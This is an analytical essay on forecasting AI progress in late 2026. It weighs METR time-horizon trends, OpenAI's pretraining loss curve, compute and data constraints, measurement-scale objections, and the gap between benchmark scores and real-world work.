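The main measures of AI progress showed no slowdown by late 2026. Growth could still hold steady, accelerate or slow over the next few years, because these patterns look almost the same at first. The forecast dates for AI exceeding human performance differ by years depending on which pattern holds.

### Three expectations from one starting point

People who expect steady exponential growth think METR's time horizon will keep doubling at a fixed interval, which has recently been about 3.6 months. The AI Futures Project's forecasters lean towards superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. *METR Time Horizons* treats the fast pace since 2024 as temporary and predicts a return to doublings of about seven months.

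If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before, the time needed for *n* doublings is:

time = *D* · (1 − *q*^*n*) / (1 − *q*)

Every path in the table starts at METR's 27 hours in November 2026. In the first three rows, *D* is 3.6 months and *q* is 0.9, 1 or 1.1. When *q* is 1, the formula reduces to *D* · *n*.

| Assumption | Horizon in May 2027 | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) | Working life (80,000 hours) |
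|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 90 hours | August 2027 | Spring 2028 | End of 2028 |
| Every doubling the same | 86 hours | Early September 2027 | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 83 hours | Late September 2027 | Spring 2029 | Late 2032 |
| Seven-month doublings from now on | 49 hours | June 2028 | Mid-2030 | Summer 2033 |

After six months, the horizons on the first three paths differ by only 8%. METR's uncertainty about a single model has been about a factor of two in either direction, so METR couldn't tell the paths apart. They reach a horizon of one working month less than two months apart, one working year a year apart, and one working life nearly four years apart. On the accelerating path, all the doublings together take no more than 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. An abrupt return to seven-month doublings would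 be detectable sooner, though confirming it might still take several new models.

Since the curve fitted to past horizons can't settle the matter, the argument is mostly about causes.

### Reasons to expect acceleration

Epoch AI tested four measures of capability for a change in trend and found that progress on three of them sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, followed a single straight line throughout. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. The acceleration may therefore be mainly in the kinds of work that developers train models to do.

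One speed-up doesn't imply that another will follow. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's assessment of Anthropic by separating the companies' records on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, but neither company sped up a second time. On this reading, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, which could explain its acceleration without any AI assistance with research. METR thought AI had caused most of that acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a straight line through 2027, whereas a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research should make the line steeper.

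Horizons could also grow superexponentially without AI doing any research, because later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, but someone who can only do one-minute tasks has a lot to learn before managing an hour's work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gives this idea some support, as it found that agents struggle more to string many actions together than to carry out single steps.

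A simple model shows how one general skill, repairing mistakes, could lengthen an agent's horizon without any new technical knowledge. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on one step in 100, and any mistake it doesn't repair ruins the task. It then has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 69 steps (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). If it learns to repair 90% of its mistakes, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 690 steps. If it repairs 99%, the horizon rises to about 6,900 steps, a hundred times the original length.

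But long projects may also require abilities that short ones don't test, such as realising after three months that the original goal was wrong. Training those abilities is slow, because each attempt takes a long time to run and to judge. Lifland and colleagues write that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, and that this assumption can change a forecast enormously. They now prefer to forecast from coding uplift, partly because the assumption matters less there.

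### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss is the newest evidence for acceleration. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, each measured after pretraining alone. OpenAI tested them on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

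According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. The later model therefore typically gave the correct token a probability of 47% (e^−0.76), up from 40% (e^−0.91) for GPT-4. OpenAI expects a smaller further drop, to a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, to bring further transformative abilities. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate and almost three years at the old one.

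A sudden steepening is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws (reviewed in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng 2026), each tenfold increase in computation reduces loss by a smaller absolute amount than the last. For loss to start falling seven times faster, OpenAI must have increased its training computation unusually quickly, found much better methods, or both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with computation on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate these causes.

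gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and a model from around March 2026 then combined two years of accumulated research. With large amounts of computing already available, the company could catch up quickly. This account fits the flat stretch as well as the steep one. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from about September 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year over the whole period. That is twice the old rate but only about a quarter of the recent one, and it may be a better guide to the long run.

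The measurements may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the chart is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small. With GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and without a correction the change would hide some of the progress made before 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that artefacts explain the whole pattern.

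A more important reason for caution is that METR found no matching break in two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and its own index, according to a research note of 5 December described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length. OpenAI's earlier gains would then have come largely from better use of tokens while its loss hardly moved, and its 2026 gains more from lower loss. Total progress could stay steady while its source changed. METR also now estimates that the fall in OpenAI's loss sped up by a factor of four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

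Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This makes gw's explanation more plausible, since a company that hadn't fallen behind had less catching up to do.

### What could run out

Reinforcement learning has been easy to expand because it began as a small part of training. If it uses 5% of a company's training computation, and its use grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share rises to 12.5%, 31% and 78% over three years. In the fourth year its share would have to exceed 100%, so from then on reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total.

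Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* estimated in May 2025 that companies could increase the computing used for reinforcement learning to about 30 times what OpenAI had used for o3. If each generation of models used ten times as much as the last, companies would reach that limit after about one and a half generations. The post still expected better algorithms to be available after that. Companies would also keep their earlier gains if progress slowed. After two years, time horizons that had doubled every three and a half months would be about ten times as long as horizons that had doubled every seven.

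Ord has argued that much recent progress came from spending more computation each time a model is used, which would become too expensive to continue. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees, and a reader's comment on it proposes comparing how fast the horizon doubles with how fast the cost of running a model on a task of that length doubles. If the horizon doubles every four months and the cost every three, replacing an hour of human work becomes more expensive with each new model, and eventually people are cheaper. If the cost doubles only every six months, replacing each hour becomes cheaper, and the point at which people would be cheaper moves further away.

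The supply of computing is a more general constraint. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it has grown three- to fourfold a year, and continuing at that pace after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Suppose a company spends $50 billion on computing this year, and each year it needs 3.5 times as much computing power and gets 40% more per dollar. Its spending would grow 2.5-fold a year and reach almost $2 trillion four years from now. OpenAI and Anthropic passed a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue in July 2026. Their revenue would have to keep growing about as fast as that spending, or investors would have to cover the difference.

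Chip supply also limits how fast companies can add computing power, however much money they have. Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, expects companies to install most of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems only in 2029, although Nvidia announced them for 2027. Data centres also need electricity and building permits, and local opposition can delay both. Such delays slow growth more often than they stop it. If a company plans to triple its computing power in a year and opponents delay a third of the new capacity, its computing power still grows 2.3-fold.

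The size of the slowdown would depend on how fast software improves. Epoch AI reports that better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. If software contributes a sixfold gain each year and computing a 3.5-fold gain, effective compute grows 21-fold a year. If growth in computing dropped to 1.5-fold, effective compute would still grow ninefold. If time horizons follow effective compute, their doubling time would then lengthen from 3.6 months to about five.

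That estimate is probably too optimistic, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks recent evidence rules out the strongest version of this worry, since AI labour has already made progress about twice as fast without computing power becoming a bottleneck. He still thinks a bottleneck is plausible later. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, and faster researchers couldn't discover those without bigger computers.

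Useful data may be harder to replace than computing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together, these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year, far below the sixfold annual gain in the last calculation. Their experiment may miss much of the progress at leading companies, which use secret methods and far larger models. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large models, and that better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible.

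If companies run out of new text, they can train on text that models write. Patel and Han didn't test whether this works, but warn that pretraining would lose its main source of progress if it doesn't. They also relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's reply that much of the past improvement in data came from trying different mixtures and keeping those that worked, and that AI could automate this sort of research early.

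### Has the predicted slowdown appeared?

The chart in *METR Time Horizons* included a path on which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026, but METR's November doubling time was 3.6 months. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview doubled the best 80% horizon, which after o3 had seemed to return to its older, slower growth rate. Some readers had taken that apparent return as an early sign of a slowdown.

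The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a second check. Its scores for August 2025 to March 2026 come from Epoch AI's record of leading models, and the September score comes from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

| Leading model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By mid-September 2026 | 166 |

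The best score rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro, and by about 14 points a year from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-6 Astra. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. This is evidence against a slowdown by September and against a large acceleration in general capability during 2026, despite the steep fall in OpenAI's loss. A slowdown could still come in 2027.

### Does "exponential" describe AI or the scale?

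Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that none of these curves can show whether AI itself is improving exponentially. That would require a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature, and AI capability has no such scale. A model that scores 60% on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one that scores 40%, but that doesn't make it 50% better.

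The capability index doesn't solve this problem. The distances it puts between models depend on assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. Lewis writes that other curves can fit the data just as well and would change those distances somewhat, though the overall trend would look much the same. He is more worried about the benchmarks, because designers choose tasks that separate the models available at the time. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores could keep rising steadily while real improvement shrank. This would show up in the statistics only if the assumption about the curves is right. A shared measurement problem may also explain why both the index and the time horizons show a break in 2024, in which case neither confirms the other.

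A short formula shows how much the choice of scale matters. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon:

*H* = *H*₀ · 2^(Δ/5)

Here Δ is the gain in index points, *H*₀ is the starting horizon and *H* is the new one. If the index rises by a steady 15 points a year, its chart is a straight line, while the horizon grows eightfold each year and its chart curves sharply upward. According to Lewis, neither chart is the true picture of progress.

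Hours, unlike index points, have a true zero, and a two-hour task takes exactly twice as long as a one-hour task. This makes hours a suitable measure for some purposes. For example, an employer can use them to measure how much paid work an agent can complete without help, because twice as many hours means twice the wages.

An hour of time horizon is not a fixed unit of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. Lewis points out that if ability rose in proportion to hours, the step between those two models would be larger than all the progress in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis also counts against equal units, because it found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were almost no harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes.

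Forecasts of the horizon are still meaningful despite Lewis's objection, because the date when an agent completes month-long tasks doesn't depend on how the axis is drawn. But the choice of scale does affect the extrapolation. Suppose the horizon was 5.3 hours in November 2025 and 27 hours a year later. Extending a straight line in hours gives a horizon of one working month in about 2033, while a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives it at about the start of 2028. The past record favours the logarithmic scale, since METR found that an exponential fitted far better than a straight line in hours. Forecasters can therefore defend the claim that horizons are growing exponentially, but to claim that AI is becoming exponentially more capable they would need a scale of capability, which nobody has.

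### Forecasts and deliberate slowdowns

Companies or governments could also decide to slow AI down, and forecasts differ in how they treat this possibility. The AI Futures Project gives dates that apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 on a similar condition. AI Impacts tells survey respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which seems to exclude a long pause. The LEAP panel and Metaculus ask when people will judge that AGI exists, so their forecasters have to allow for a slowdown. Extending a trend line, as in the table above, assumes that nobody intervenes.

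Assuming that nobody slows down can change a forecast substantially. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond that date. The overall chance of it arriving by then is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, so the median moves past 2027 even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

The leading companies are now publicly discussing such a slowdown. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record partly to propose common limits, under which each company would commit not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes work on shared measures and argues that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss.

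A limit of 0.70, for example, would stop a company with a loss of 0.76 in about five months at OpenAI's recent pace. But it might slow overall progress much less than that suggests. Lorica summarises Anthropic's concern that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover, and use the waiting time to find better training methods.

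## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Benchmark gains carry over well to work whose results are easy to check, such as rewriting a program, and less well to work that depends on judgement. Inside OpenAI and Google, agents seem reliable only on much shorter tasks than their benchmark scores suggest. Whether this gap is growing matters more to forecasters than its size, because a constant gap delays every milestone by the same number of months, while a growing one could delay later milestones by many years.

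### Why scores could run ahead of usefulness

A typical benchmark task is self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, and that the goal may change along the way. People may also disagree about whether finished work was done well. Lee expects these complications to matter more as AI takes on projects lasting weeks or months. Researchers can't easily measure AI on such projects, partly because employers struggle to judge how well people do on them.

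Training adds to the problem, because reinforcement learning improves models most at tasks that a computer can check, the kind that benchmarks contain. The recent speed-up that Epoch AI found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

Suppose a project has five steps that a computer can check and five that need judgement, and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It completes the project 11% of the time. If training raises its success on each checkable step to 99% and leaves its judgement unchanged, it completes the project 31% of the time. On a benchmark of only the five checkable steps, its completion rate would rise from 33% to 95%.

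### The case against METR's chart

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time horizons are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace office workers. He complains, among other things, that the tasks are unrealistic because none involves working or competing with other agents, and few penalise a single mistake. In its 2025 paper, METR rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. The best time horizon was then about an hour, so that result is old, but METR still describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work.

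Witkin mainly criticises METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. METR recruited people for its largest set of tasks mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and the 97 tasks it used from that set had only about three successful attempts each. When METR also had people fix problems in its own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired. A task recorded as five hours long might therefore take someone who knows the code between 17 minutes and an hour.

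METR responds that a horizon describes what a newcomer to a project could do. That comparison is reasonable for measuring ability, because the model is also new to the project. But the time maintainers take is more relevant for predicting whether a company would replace an experienced engineer.

Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work. But METR also offered bonuses, including one for the fastest person, equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task. Suppose three people attempt a task that takes four hours on average, at $80 an hour. Someone who takes an extra hour earns another $80 but could lose a one-in-three chance of a $320 bonus, which is worth about $107. Most people would therefore have had little reason to work slowly, though someone who didn't expect to be the fastest would have had more.

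Another objection is that the benchmark may be contaminated. About a third of the tasks in the largest set have public solutions, which models may have seen during training. This could raise scores on some tasks but not others and distort the fitted curve.

METR's defenders reply that if every recorded human time is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. Witkin doubts that the factor is the same for all tasks, because specialists may save a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones. For example, a measured horizon that rises from one hour to 32 hours in 20 months doubles every four months. If specialists needed half the recorded time for one-hour tasks but an eighth of it for 32-hour tasks, the horizon in specialists' time would rise only from half an hour to four hours, doubling every 6.7 months.

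ErnestScribbler suspects that METR's strongest professionals did its hardest tasks, which could push the error the other way. Testing either idea would require more data from METR. ErnestScribbler did test Witkin's claim that uncertainty about human times would make the error bars enormous, and found that including this uncertainty widened them by only 14%. But that calculation can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of people.

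METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differ. This makes it less likely that the trend comes from how METR timed one set of software tasks. These findings aren't evidence about messy work, because the tasks in the other fields also come from benchmarks.

### Naam's comparison with work inside companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses results that OpenAI and Google have published about agents working for their own staff to estimate the agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time. He compares this with the 80% horizon expected on METR's tasks, which he converts from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The benchmark horizon is 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Using figures from the original *AI 2027* scenario instead of the benchmark figures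 raises the ratios to 111 and 114.

Naam also estimates that the best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The OpenAI figure is plausible. In October, agents there succeeded at 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. A METR-style curve fitted to those two results gives an 80% success rate for tasks of about 16 minutes. But this is a long extrapolation, because the calculation uses no tasks shorter than two hours.

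The benchmark side of the comparison is even less certain, as different methods show:

| Estimate of the 80% benchmark horizon | Horizon | Multiple of 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Naam, best models on 1 September | 26.7 hours | 133 |
| Naam, same models as in OpenAI's internal data | About 6.6 hours | 33 |
| METR's 27 hours at 50% success, converted with GPT-5's curve | About 5 hours | About 25 |
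| GPT-6 Astra's index score, at five points per doubling from GPT-5 | About 3.8 hours | About 19 |

One of the three objections Naam discusses is that the index may not be the best measure. The choice of measure matters, since the multiples in the table differ by a factor of seven, but even the smallest is large.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which compares the best models from any company with agents at OpenAI, but not the 33-fold gap, which uses the same models on both sides.

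The third objection is that some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible, for example because the data don't exist. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent then has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones (0.80/0.85). If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, an 80% horizon of five hours would drop to about 54 minutes, while a 50% horizon of 27 hours would drop only to about 17. This would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to about sixfold. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, agents could never reach 80%, however short the tasks were.

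Naam's comparison is good evidence that a five-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean researchers can hand over five-hour tasks and expect them to be done. But it can't show how much of the difference comes from weaknesses in the models, because the tasks and the rules for counting success also differ. OpenAI counts a task as a failure if a person stepped in.

### Work without an answer key

Models did badly on the two judgement tasks in METR's November tests, which were designing evaluations of AI and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff said none of the models' evaluations were useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America.

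The evaluation-design result would be more informative with a human baseline. If METR's staff also rejected most designs by capable newcomers, a score of zero would count less against the models. A zero also can't show whether the designs are getting better. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, while on coding and optimisation tasks the models already usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

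In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and concentrated on the wrong information. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

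Automatic tests can also overstate the quality of ordinary code. METR found that agents' success rates fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole. According to METR's *Notes*, it found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent agents' code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, a model with a score of 80% would produce acceptable code for only about 40% of the problems. METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit, because agents might do better with human feedback, as human programmers do.

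But if maintainers kept rejecting half of the working code, even a model that passed every test would produce acceptable code only half the time.

### Are developers getting faster?

Productivity trials measure usefulness more directly, because developers do their own work with and without AI. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, says that more recent models speed developers up materially.

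By then METR considered this type of trial unreliable and thought the true speedup was probably larger than its data suggested. Some developers refused to take part because they expected AI to speed up their work. Others took part but withheld the tasks they expected it to help with most.

Suppose a developer has 20 one-hour tasks, and AI lets them do ten of the tasks three times as fast and the other ten 1.1 times as fast. Across all 20 tasks, the developer works 1.6 times as fast. If the developer leaves eight of the ten tasks on which AI helps most out of a trial, the trial measures a speedup of only 1.2 times.

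Many developers had also started running several agents at once, which makes the time recorded for each task misleading. A developer who finishes three tasks together in two hours may record two hours for each. If each task would have taken one hour without AI, AI seems to have halved the developer's speed, although the three tasks took two hours in total instead of three.

METR tried to avoid these problems in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), that gave all participants the same task and randomly assigned each of them an AI model. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

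This shows that progress between the two models made people faster as well as raising the models' scores, but not how much either model helps compared with no AI. The pilot used only one task, and a program's running time is easy to measure. The speedup could be smaller for work that is harder to measure, such as choosing a research direction.

### Large projects that succeeded

Some completed projects suggest that benchmarks understate what AI can do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a team a year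 or two.

Cotra argues that by February 2026, agents were doing better on software projects lasting months than one would expect from their measured time horizons. The results were imperfect, but they are evidence that benchmarks don't always overstate AI's ability to do real work.

Rewrites are unusually well suited to AI, though, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do and engineers can compare the two automatically. Engineers can also divide much of the work into small pieces, so a rewrite that takes a team a year may not be a year-long task in METR's sense.

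AI's recent success with famous mathematical problems suggests that training on checkable answers can also produce some judgement. Computers can check many proofs, but a mathematician has to choose a promising approach long before there is a proof to check. In the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however, the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the search, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, so part of that judgement was human.

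### A fixed gap or a widening one?

Suppose real work always lags behind the benchmark by the same factor *g*. Each milestone then arrives late by:

delay = *D* · log₂(*g*)

*D* is the doubling time of the benchmark horizon. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months it delays every milestone by about 18 months.

| Constant gap | Delay if *D* = 3.6 months | Delay if *D* = 7 months |
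|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 12 months | 23 months |
| 33-fold | 18 months | 35 months |
| 133-fold | 25 months | 49 months |

These delays matter for a forecast for 2027, but they don't undermine the method, because a forecaster can add 18 months to every date and keep the same trend.

If real-work horizons double more slowly than benchmark horizons, the delay between them keeps growing. With doubling times of five months for real work and 3.6 months for benchmarks, each doubling adds 1.4 months to the delay. The table starts from Naam's 12-minute horizon at OpenAI in October 2026 and shows when agents would complete tasks of one working month (167 hours) 80% of the time.

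| Doubling time in real work | A working month at 80% success |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months (constant gap) | About September 2029 |
| 5 months | About late 2030 |
| 19 months | About early 2042 |

Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. That result depends heavily on the choice of 80%. A METR-type curve fitted to OpenAI's published success rates gives a 50% horizon that doubled about every five months between March and October. The 80% horizon from the same curve rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, which would mean one doubling in 19 months.

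The slow growth at 80% may mostly reflect the tasks agents are given rather than the models. If a fixed share of requests is impossible, better agents succeed more often on long tasks, but their success rate on short tasks still can't exceed the share that is possible. The fitted curve therefore becomes flatter, and its 80% point hardly moves. Researchers at OpenAI have also been giving agents longer and more high-level tasks, which would hold success rates down even as the agents improved.

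The five-month figure is less sensitive to these problems and suggests that the gap is widening slowly, if at all. But it is based on only seven months of data from one company. OpenAI could test it properly by giving each new model the same sample of old requests, with the impossible ones removed, and having researchers grade the results without knowing which model produced them.
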